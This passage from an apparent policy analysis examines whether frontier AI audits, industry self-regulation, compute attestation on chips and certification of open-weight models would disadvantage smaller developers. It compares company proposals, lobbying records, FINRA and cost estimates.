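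Anthropic would apply these duties to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The plan would therefore cover a well-funded challenger before it has sold anything. Company C in the earlier example, with $4 billion of spending over three years and no revenue, would need an evaluator, though it escapes the audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. Small developers would be exempt, and so would Company B, which has spent half as much as Company C and has modest sales.

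One of Anthropic's proposals would protect the leading developers' business as well as the public. Covered developers would report "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers, and it is one of the faster ways for a weaker developer to catch up.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for yearly audits like those in Illinois and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, which would prevent the kind of queue that hurts small firms most. The plan also states that rules should not lock today's industry structure into law.

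Even so, smaller developers could lose government sales under OpenAI's plan. It would bar federal agencies from buying products for sensitive uses if those products relied on a frontier model that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. If CAISI tested the best-known models first, a smaller lab could release its model on time and still wait months to sell it to agencies for those uses.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own safety framework. Established audit firms would check its compliance once a year, using a predefined set of documents. The developer could respond to their findings before the report became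 final, and the report would go only to FARO. Walker's (2026) announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits voluntary, but under the paper's proposal, FARO would ensure that companies take part.

The secrecy would help a famous company more than an unknown one, because a hospital could not read the audit report of a developer it had never heard of. FARO could fix this by publishing a short summary of each result.

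In a 2023 plan, Microsoft asked for the heaviest rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company wanted a new regulator to license powerful models before release and to license the data centres that train them. Microsoft, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, could get a data-centre licence far more easily than a small cloud company. Sam Altman of OpenAI also recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. OpenAI's 2026 plan does not include licences for models, so at least one leading developer has moved away from the kind of rule most likely to keep competitors out.

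Meta opposes any review that holds up a release. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg proposes that developers share partly trained models with the government during training. He wrote that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Pielemeier and colleagues say the essay does not mention outside audits. In a later post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) described hiring independent evaluators as good practice that other labs can simply adopt.

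The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strict as its own proposals. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argues that a patchwork of state laws wastes developers' resources, especially at start-ups. A single rule would save a small company some legal work. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan depends on do not exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws before creating them, the Illinois audit could end without a replacement.

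### What their rivals say

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls the largest labs' plans a cartel. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant companies writing the safety standards and deciding how fast the technology develops while asking for exemptions from competition law.

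His main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for admitting others. It admitted several more in the 1980s and 1990s, but by 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. Congress created a formal application process in 2006, and newcomers used it, but the same three agencies still issue about 95 per cent of ratings. This suggests that governments should publish their criteria for AI evaluators before designating the first one, as SB 813 requires California to do.

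Investors in start-ups have made similar complaints for years. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm has backed OpenAI as well as many small companies, so its interests are mixed. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and feared that open research would suffer. Meta was giving away its models' weights at the time, so it had an interest in keeping that legal.

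These critics seldom explain how a company's wishes become law. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* offers a plausible explanation: lawmakers are under pressure to act but lack expertise, so they ask the firms they intend to regulate for help. The resulting rules could favour those firms without any bad faith, because engineers naturally recommend the precautions their employer already takes.

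In July 2026 most of the accused companies publicly took the critics' side on open-weight models. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models* that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined Cohere, Meta and Nvidia in a letter supporting such models, which had 77 signatories within days. Nichols (2026) notes in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Anthropic was the only one of AI's biggest companies that did not sign. Signing a letter takes little effort, though, and a company could praise open models while lobbying for a rule that developers of those models could not meet.

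The complaint is strongest against plans for a joint slowdown. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace frontier AI. Critics replied that a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power just as others were trying to catch up (reported in Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). A pause that applied to every developer would preserve the current ranking for as long as it lasted, whereas a pause on the leaders alone would help their rivals. An audit would not preserve the ranking in this way unless it delayed developers.

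### Who supported which bill

If the leaders wanted audits as a barrier, they should have supported bills that required them. Their record is mixed.

| Bill | Outside check | Support from large developers | Industry opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly audit | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Yearly audit from 2030, in an earlier draft | Anthropic, after the audit duty was gone | Trade groups | Law without an audit |
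| New York RAISE Act | Yearly audit, in an earlier version | Not for the audit duty | Heavy lobbying | Law without an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly audit | Anthropic, OpenAI | Trade groups | Law with an audit |
| California SB 813 (2026) | State designation of auditors | OpenAI | Business Software Alliance | Law, with no duty on developers |

Four of these bills at some point required developers to hire an auditor, but only the Illinois bill became law with that requirement. New York's legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Illinois, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that audits were premature because no certified auditors or agreed methods existed. The first two groups'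 members include Google, Amazon and Meta, so some of the largest companies at least indirectly opposed a law that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

The trade groups have also continued to oppose lighter measures. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and other software companies, opposed SB 813 and the registry law, AB 1405. The group feared a separate Californian auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. From 2029, the registry law will bar unregistered people from conducting audits that companies need in order to comply with state law, so it could also limit the number of auditors.

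This record is fairly good evidence that the leading developers have not campaigned together to impose audits. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a rule that mainly burdened their small rivals, because several of these bills exempted small developers. A company that opposes being audited might still support a costly licence requirement that applied to every developer.

Lobbying can also favour the largest developers by weakening a rule. When legislators drop an audit requirement, a little-known developer may lose a chance to win customers' trust.

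Anthropic's federal lobbying shows that a company's private position can differ from its public one. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

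The leaked bill is good evidence that a leading developer drafts legislation for itself, but poor evidence of a plan to exclude competitors. Anthropic's June framework had already listed court enforcement as an option, and the bill uses that lighter version. Without licences, developers would have more evaluators to choose from, and approval would delay fewer models. A small developer would probably prefer the leaked bill to the June framework, even though the public might be less safe.

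A week later, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to unnamed sources cited at second hand in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026). If that is accurate, Anthropic had enough influence to delay a bipartisan bill, which a ten-person start-up probably could not do. But large companies do not automatically get the federal bills they want. The draft Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry as well as civil society and labour groups, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.

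The leaders also have access to the president. On September 29, 2026, Zuckerberg spoke with President Trump outside the White House while Amodei addressed reporters there. This access is valuable, but the two men want nearly opposite rules on releasing models, so at most one of them can get the rules he wants.

The developers and their executives have also funded opposing sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit a few months after Brockman had helped fund the campaign against Bores, who wrote a similar one. Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI may not have been inconsistent,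 but the episode makes it risky to infer a single motive from the company's public statements.

### Why support for a rule does not reveal the motive

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers wanted to sell alcohol when the shops were shut. Their support looked the same to a legislator. An AI company can have both kinds of motive for supporting regulation, since its safety staff may fear a catastrophe while its sales staff see an advantage over competitors.

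Large developers also have commercial reasons, unrelated to excluding start-ups, to support audits. A new law adds little cost for a company that already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators. Most of the extra cost falls on less careful competitors, many of which are large. Anthropic, for example, might gain more from an audit of Meta or xAI than from the failure of a lab with 40 employees. A company may also support a moderate law to avoid a harsher one after an accident, or to replace several different state laws with one.

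Better evidence would come from policies that a company should accept if it wants only safety, but would rather avoid if it wants to burden smaller rivals. Replacing separate audit fees with pooled funding is one example. If labs contributed in proportion to revenue, smaller labs would avoid most of their audit costs, and the audits would be no weaker. Anthropic suggests pooled funding, which counts in its favour, but it does not say how much each company should contribute. Equal contributions would remove most of the benefit for smaller labs.

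The critics would also have a strong case if a company lobbied to extend audits to developers with $10 million in revenue without showing that their models were dangerous. None of the 2026 plans proposes this. Anthropic's spending test comes closest, but a developer that spends over $1 billion a year can afford a $2 million audit.

Share prices could also help show whether a rule favours the largest developers. If investors expected a new rule to drive out competitors, the leaders' shares should rise on the news and smaller developers' shares should fall, whereas a rule that was only expensive should lower both. This test is of little use for now because many developers are privately held and others belong to companies with much larger businesses. Emails and drafts disclosed in a lawsuit would be more revealing, and the leaked bill shows that private documents can change the conclusion.

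### Who writes the technical standards?

Laws often leave the details to standards committees, where influence is harder for outsiders to see. Under the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk product complies if it follows the official European standards. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write most of these through a joint committee, JTC 21. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies, compared with 9 per cent for civil society.

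Even when most of the experts drafting a standard come from companies, the largest developers do not necessarily control the result. The companies include manufacturers and European software firms with different interests, and national standards bodies hold the final votes. Companies also know things about AI systems that a committee of officials would not. Still, sending experts to meetings is another fixed cost. If it takes the equivalent of one full-time employee, that is a tenth of a ten-person start-up's staff but a negligible share of Microsoft's. The EU pays an association to represent small businesses in standards work, but one representative cannot know every start-up's product.

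Consultancies have their own interest in complicated standards, which bring them clients. The result could be long documentation requirements that established software companies already meet and newcomers do not. This unplanned form of capture is probably a more realistic danger than a secret plan by the frontier labs.

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaigners complained that this gave them privileged access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, as did smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, but Meta refused. The smaller developers' signatures and Meta's refusal are some evidence that the leading developers did not shape the code to exclude smaller competitors.

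American standards could give the leaders a more direct role. Google suggests that FARO could draw on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Google also wants other governments to accept models that FARO has verified. The leaders' own practices could then become a condition of selling abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* also criticises Google for helping to define which harms count as AI problems.

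### FINRA and America's small brokers

Google partly modelled FARO on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, which is funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed copying FINRA for AI in April 2026, two months before Google's paper, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also supports a version of the idea. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

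Critics of the model can point out that the number of brokerage firms has fallen by about a third. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms at the end of 2007, the year it was founded, and about 3,300 at the end of 2023. About nine in ten members are small firms, which FINRA defines as those with up to 150 registered representatives, so most of the firms that disappeared were probably small too. The number of representatives stayed above 600,000 throughout, so the average firm grew.

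FINRA's rules may have contributed. Every member needs written supervisory procedures and a chief compliance officer, however few people it employs. But brokers also went through the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2019 the biggest online brokers stopped charging commission on share trades, which small firms found hard to match. Many brokers switched to giving advice for a yearly fee. Investment advisers answer to the SEC or a state regulator instead of FINRA, and by 2023 more than 15,000 of them were registered with the SEC.

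The number of advisers may have grown because brokers left to escape FINRA's rules, or because they followed clients who preferred fees to commissions. A researcher could test these explanations by comparing how many small brokers and small advisers closed before and after one expensive FINRA rule took effect. The overall decline doesn't prove that FINRA drove out small firms or that it is harmless to them.

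FINRA controls entry more tightly than FARO would. A new broker cannot deal with the public until FINRA has approved its application, which can take six months. Under Google's plan, a developer would attest to its own compliance before a release, so it would not have to wait for approval. That could change if FARO later required audits of the models themselves before release.

FINRA gives small firms some protection by letting them elect three board members, as many as large firms elect, and by having more members from outside the industry than from within it. Google's proposed board would mix independent directors and industry representatives but reserve no seats for smaller developers. Only companies that have developed a frontier model would be members, so a start-up that builds on someone else's model would have no vote on rules that affect its supplier.

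Google's other examples, which include the American Medical Association and state bar associations, are less reassuring, because economists have long accused doctors' and lawyers' organisations of limiting entry to keep fees high. Competition law offers some defence, and *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a legal article on self-regulation, treats it as the central limit on what such bodies can do. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. The board could not claim immunity from competition law because the state had not actively supervised it. FARO would have a federal supervisor, and how closely that agency examined FARO's rules would matter more to small developers than whether FARO was described as "independent". Gomez fears that the large labs will obtain an exemption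 from competition law, which would remove the protection that stopped the dental board.

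## Would compute attestation shut out smaller developers?

Compute attestation could shut out smaller developers if a law let only approved chips and software run, or if big customers refused to rent anything else. The American bill that has advanced furthest would instead require location checks on exported chips, which could cost as little as a dollar per chip. For a small firm, who decides which hardware and software can pass a check may matter more than its price.

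### How a chip proves what it is running

Nvidia's H100 chip signs its reports with a secret key. Nvidia gives each chip its own key during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only that chip can produce its signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

When the chip starts, it measures its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The measurement is a short string of digits calculated from all of the firmware, and changing even one character of the firmware produces a different string. To check the chip, a customer sends it a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing its measurements and that number, which shows that the report is new.

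The customer's software, called the verifier, then checks that the signature belongs to a chip with an Nvidia certificate, that Nvidia has not withdrawn the certificate, and that the measurements match the values Nvidia publishes for its firmware. Nvidia offers an online service that runs these checks. Customers can instead run the verifier themselves, but they still rely on Nvidia for the approved values and the list of withdrawn certificates.

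A passed check means a genuine chip is running known firmware. It does not reveal what the customer is training, how many operations the training has used or whether the model is safe. A failed check is ambiguous too, since a chip would fail whether an engineer had repaired a fault in its firmware or someone had tampered with it.

Whoever holds the signing keys decides which chips can get a valid certificate. If a regulator accepted only Nvidia's certificates, a start-up's chip would fail attestation however good it was. Whoever keeps the approved list decides which software passes, so a small cloud company with older chips would fail once Nvidia stopped updating them if the list contained only the newest firmware.

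### Phones, PCs and websites

Consumer devices have had attestation for much longer than AI chips. In 2003 the security engineer Ross Anderson warned that "trusted computing", a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to let PCs prove which software they were running, could harm competition. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office already had to install another program, train its staff and convert its files. If its clients had locked their documents to approved software, the firm would also need permission from perhaps a thousand clients. Most firms would stay with Office, and Microsoft could then charge them more.

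Most PCs now contain a suitable security chip, but offices still exchange documents that competing programs can open. The effect on competition has depended on the rules around the hardware. For Windows 8, released in 2012, Microsoft required PC manufacturers to let owners switch off a check that blocks unapproved operating systems, but forbade this on devices with Arm processors. Owners could therefore install any version of Linux, a free alternative to Windows, on the PCs but not on the Arm devices.

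The harm has been clearer for older machines. Windows 11 officially requires a recent security chip and a recent processor, and Microsoft ended ordinary free support for Windows 10 in October 2025. The research firm Canalys had estimated that this could turn about 240 million PCs into waste.

Google controls the most widely used list of approved Android versions. Its Play Integrity service tells an app whether a phone runs a version that Google has certified. GrapheneOS, an alternative version designed for extra security, does not pass the standard check, so some banking apps will not run on it. Its developers complain that the check passes certified phones that have gone years without a security update.

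The phone's hardware does not force this result. Android also has a more neutral form of attestation, which reports whose key signed the operating system, and an app maker could use it to accept GrapheneOS. Few do, because they would have to maintain their own list for a small number of users. An AI customer would probably also choose Nvidia's ready-made list over compiling its own.

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device. Mozilla and other browser makers objected that websites could then refuse unfamiliar browsers. The engineers had considered withholding the statement from a random share of visits, so that websites could not require it without turning away legitimate visitors. Google dropped the plan that November in favour of a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

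Google needed support from websites and other browser companies, and their opposition helped stop the plan. A legal requirement would not depend on such support. But AI companies that spend millions on chips can negotiate with a supplier in a way that phone owners cannot. The consumer cases show which products a list kept out, but not how much market share the list's owner gained.

### Four proposals for AI chips

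| Proposal | Who would pay | Size of cluster covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on large training runs | Developers and data centres for record-keeping; governments for inspections | Large clusters; regulators would set the limit | Research |
| Location checks | Exporters, and probably their customers through higher prices | Any number of exported data-centre chips | Bill in Congress; Nvidia offers a monitoring tool |
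| Customer checks | Cloud companies | Depends on the rule; could cover every foreign customer | Existing sanctions checks; broader rule proposed in 2024 |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Chip makers, then buyers | Any cluster built from the new chips | Research designs |

The idea of checking large training runs goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how training produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster. The design would keep the developer's model and data confidential and would not affect consumer devices.

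Spot checks under such a scheme would mostly find big runs. Suppose a country has a million chips and a forbidden run uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If every chip in the run holds a snapshot, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random will find at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

For a run on 100 chips, the inspector would need to examine about 30,000 chips to have the same chance. Regulators would therefore have a practical reason to leave small clusters alone. By the earlier estimate of 69 million chip-hours, about 32,000 H100s would need 90 days to reach the 10^26 operations used in American laws. A cloud company with 500 chips would need almost 16 years.

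Location checks are much closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, the Senate's annual defence bill was expected to include the act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. In mid-November, senators were still considering whether to include it.

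The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June for the House defence bill. It covers data-centre chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one, with no minimum quantity. The Commerce Department could require inspections, location signals or other methods to check chips. If a chip failed the check, the department could require a report, but it would not have to require a kill switch or a physical change to the hardware.

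A location check usually measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Attestation identifies the chip that sent a reply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

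Some of the technology is already in use. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, and confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said that Google's parent, Alphabet, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. A company that has already built such a system would meet a location rule more easily than a company starting from nothing.

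Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and that the chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence. Reuters reported that under Foster's original plan, unlicensed chips would not have started up. A licensing rule would resemble Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centres. It would be far more dangerous to a small firm than a location check, because a start-up that lost its licence through a clerical error would lose the use of its hardware, while a large company could move the work to another data centre.

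In a customer check, the cloud company finds out who is renting its chips and perhaps for what purpose. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It had not completed the rule when the administration changed a year later. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests that, if export rules are extended to cloud access, providers could also compare a customer's stated purpose with company records and other public information.

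Hardware-enabled guarantees would go furthest, because the hardware itself would enforce the rules. A 2025 design by James Petrie and colleagues adds a second processor that monitors how the AI chip is used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, or stop one that did not. The designers want the system to accept updated rules and to be open source so that outsiders can inspect it. Open code would make favouritism harder to hide, but someone would still have to sign the updates, and that power would be more valuable than control of a list used only to report mismatches.

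### What a small cloud company would pay

A cloud company with 500 H100s, rented out 60 per cent of the time at $2 an hour, would earn about $5.3 million a year. A company with a million chips on the same terms would earn about $10.5 billion. The table compares what three kinds of check might cost each company per year.

| Requirement | Small cloud | Large cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks at $1 per chip | $500 (0.01% of revenue) | $1 million (0.01%) |
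| Quarterly inspections at $15,000 per visit | $60,000 for one site (1.1%) | $1.2 million for 20 sites (0.01%) |
| Customer checks at $150,000 per employee | $150,000 for one employee (2.9%) | $30 million for 200 employees (0.3%) |

These amounts are assumptions, but the figure of a dollar per chip has some support. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is under a dollar each for the whole period. A cloud company could still pay more if it had to change its network or investigate false alarms.

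Inspections and customer checks, like audits, have fixed costs that are harder for small companies to bear. A small cloud company needs at least one person who can handle suspicious customers, even if it has very few. It may turn away foreign start-ups instead of investigating them, which would leave small developers with fewer places to rent chips. Exempting customers who rent only a few chips would avoid most of these problems, although a provider might still need to notice when a small customer grew into a large one.

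The House amendment would let companies headquartered in the United States use a cheaper method. They could sign periodic statements that all their chips abroad are accounted for, if the Commerce Department found that they kept secure control of the hardware. Microsoft could use this option for a data centre in Malaysia, and so could a small American company. A Malaysian cloud company could use it only if the department judged it reliable. The department could also set different requirements for different companies, so it could make them easier for small foreign firms or for well-known American ones.

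A longer deadline would help firms with little compliance experience. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the committee's version gives the department a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who has no legal background, considers the new deadlines far too long, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Giving only small firms a later deadline would keep most of the benefit with less delay overall.

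### Old chips, rival chips and home computers

The largest cost could be replacing hardware that cannot produce the required proof. Nvidia's attestation service does not support the A100, the H100's predecessor. If the small cloud company has 500 A100s and rents each for $1 an hour, it takes in $2.6 million a year. It could do the same work with 250 H100s if each is twice as fast, but these would cost $6.25 million at $25,000 apiece. That is more than two years' revenue and thousands of times the yearly cost of location checks.

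No current American bill would require this replacement at home, because the text before the U.S. House does not apply to chips in the United States. Abroad, a company might be able to keep its older chips if the department accepted inspections instead of signed location signals. Second-hand buyers would need to take care, since a sale between firms within a foreign country also counts as a transfer. If this made foreign buyers more reluctant, more used chips might stay in the United States, where small cloud companies could buy them more cheaply.

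Smaller chip makers have the same fixed-cost problem as small cloud providers. A $1 million location system costs Nvidia almost nothing per chip, but for a start-up that has exported 2,000 chips it comes to $500 each, which is still only 2 per cent of the price of a $25,000 chip. Building a secret key and a secure way to sign reports into a new design would cost more, but the amendment does not require new hardware. A regulator that accepted only one manufacturer's format would do much more harm, because competitors would have to copy that format or lose the customers that need approval.

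Nvidia does not appear to want such a rule. It campaigns against "backdoors" and "kill switches", and its industry association opposed the Chip Security Act. But Nvidia has sales to protect, so its opposition does not prove that the rule is harmless to competitors. If the rule became law, Nvidia would be well placed to run the checks, and it might learn where its customers keep their chips and how many they have. It also owns part of CoreWeave, a cloud company that competes with some of those customers. A neutral body could instead run the servers for these checks and give regulators only the result of each one.

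Independent suppliers also want the work. GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, supports the Act in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper it wrote with ASF. Having several suppliers would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but only if the government let them compete. The market for privacy-compliance tools became much more concentrated after the GDPR took effect, and the same could happen here.

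People who run models on their own computers would mostly be unaffected. The House amendment covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft it examined also excluded consumer hardware. The exemption depends on where a chip is meant to be used, so it might not cover a hobbyist abroad who buys an old data-centre chip. A private company could also shut legal but unattested home computers out of its online service, as some banking apps do with phones.

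### When attestation helps an unknown provider

Attestation can also help a small firm, because customers can check its chips even if they have never heard of the firm. A hospital may hesitate to send patient records to a cloud company with 20 employees. If the company runs an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, the hospital can confirm that the chip is running approved firmware before releasing the records. The hardware then keeps the data encrypted whenever it leaves the protected part of the machine, so the cloud company's staff should not be able to read it. The hospital still has to trust Nvidia and the maker of the main processor, but it would also have to trust them if it used a large cloud company.

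The small firm doesn't need an auditor for this, so attestation could close part of the trust gap at very little cost. But the hospital would still want to know whether the company could keep its service running, which a signed report cannot show.

Remote checks could also spare small firms some inspections. Avellar considers site visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and suggests automatic location checks first, with a video or site inspection only if something looks wrong. In the example above, the small cloud company would save almost all of the $60,000 it would otherwise spend on inspections. The government also has a reason to prefer this approach, since Avellar finds that the agency responsible for export controls has a small budget and outdated technology.

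Cheaper checks, such as location checks, might widen access to chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, argues that location checks would let officials approve more sales, and that without them officials must either restrict exports broadly or accept more smuggling. The House amendment asks the department to recommend ways of loosening export limits for chips with security mechanisms, but does not require it to loosen any. If officials did loosen them, a small cloud company in Southeast Asia might gain more from a faster export licence than it lost through the checks.

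The most useful proof for developers would show that a training run stayed below a legal limit, because it could replace an inspection of their code and records. Today's H100 reports cannot show this. Until chips can, a small developer that must prove how much compute it used will still need records and someone the regulator trusts to read them.

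## Can open-weight developers be audited or certified?

An auditor can examine a company that publishes its model's weights, and can test those weights more freely than a private model. But no auditor can vouch for the versions other people make later. A rule that requires developers to supervise their models after release can therefore shut out open-weight developers of any size. Their models are often the cheapest alternative to the leading companies' products.

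### Rules written for one company in control

Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) points out that many safety bills assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens to it afterwards. That is true of a private model. If a tester finds that it gives useful advice on making a poison, the developer can retrain it, add a filter or close the accounts of people who ask. A developer that has published the weights can fix only its own copy. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter in favour of open models, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

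Some audits avoid this problem. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, and can read the company's records and question its staff even if it publishes its weights. The FRONTIER Act's security requirement covers only "nonpublic model weights", so developers have one less task for the weights they publish. Incident reporting is harder, because a developer that never sees how people use its model will learn of fewer incidents.

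An open model may also have no single owner, although this is rare at the frontier. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million by the earlier estimate, so volunteers are unlikely to pay for one. Unclear ownership mostly affects smaller models and adapted copies of large ones.

### Which version gets the certificate?

A certifier can identify the exact weights it tested by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, which serves as a fingerprint. A hospital could then confirm that it had downloaded the same file. But any change to the weights, even a harmless one such as compressing them to fit on fewer chips, produces a different fingerprint. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the filters and other software around the model, which affect how safe it is in use.

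Certifying every version separately would be expensive. If 500 companies adapt a model and each pays $60,000 for a certificate, they spend $30 million in total. If the certifier accepts the original model's certificate plus a $2,000 repeat test of each adapted version, the companies spend $1 million. The certifier would still need a rule for which changes are too large for the repeat test.

Public weights make some of an auditor's work easier because auditors don't have to negotiate access with the developer, even for random repeat checks like those in Gujarat. Researchers can also study the model's inner workings, or retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

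Testing a very large model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $50,000 a month. An evaluation group could afford that, and a small developer would not have to host the group's staff.

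An auditor of an open-weight model still needs the developer's cooperation for some information, just as with a private model. The European Commission notes that publishing a model does not necessarily disclose much about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The weights also do not show what the developer knew about a danger before release.

### Whose computing counts under the FRONTIER Act?

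Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, releasing a model's weights is a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that sold access to a frontier model in March and then published its weights in September would have to publish a second report by the day of the release. If it had published the weights in March, it would need only one report. For the very large developers, the Under Secretary of Commerce could also order an extra assessment by an IVO after a substantial modification, but the release would not have to wait for it.

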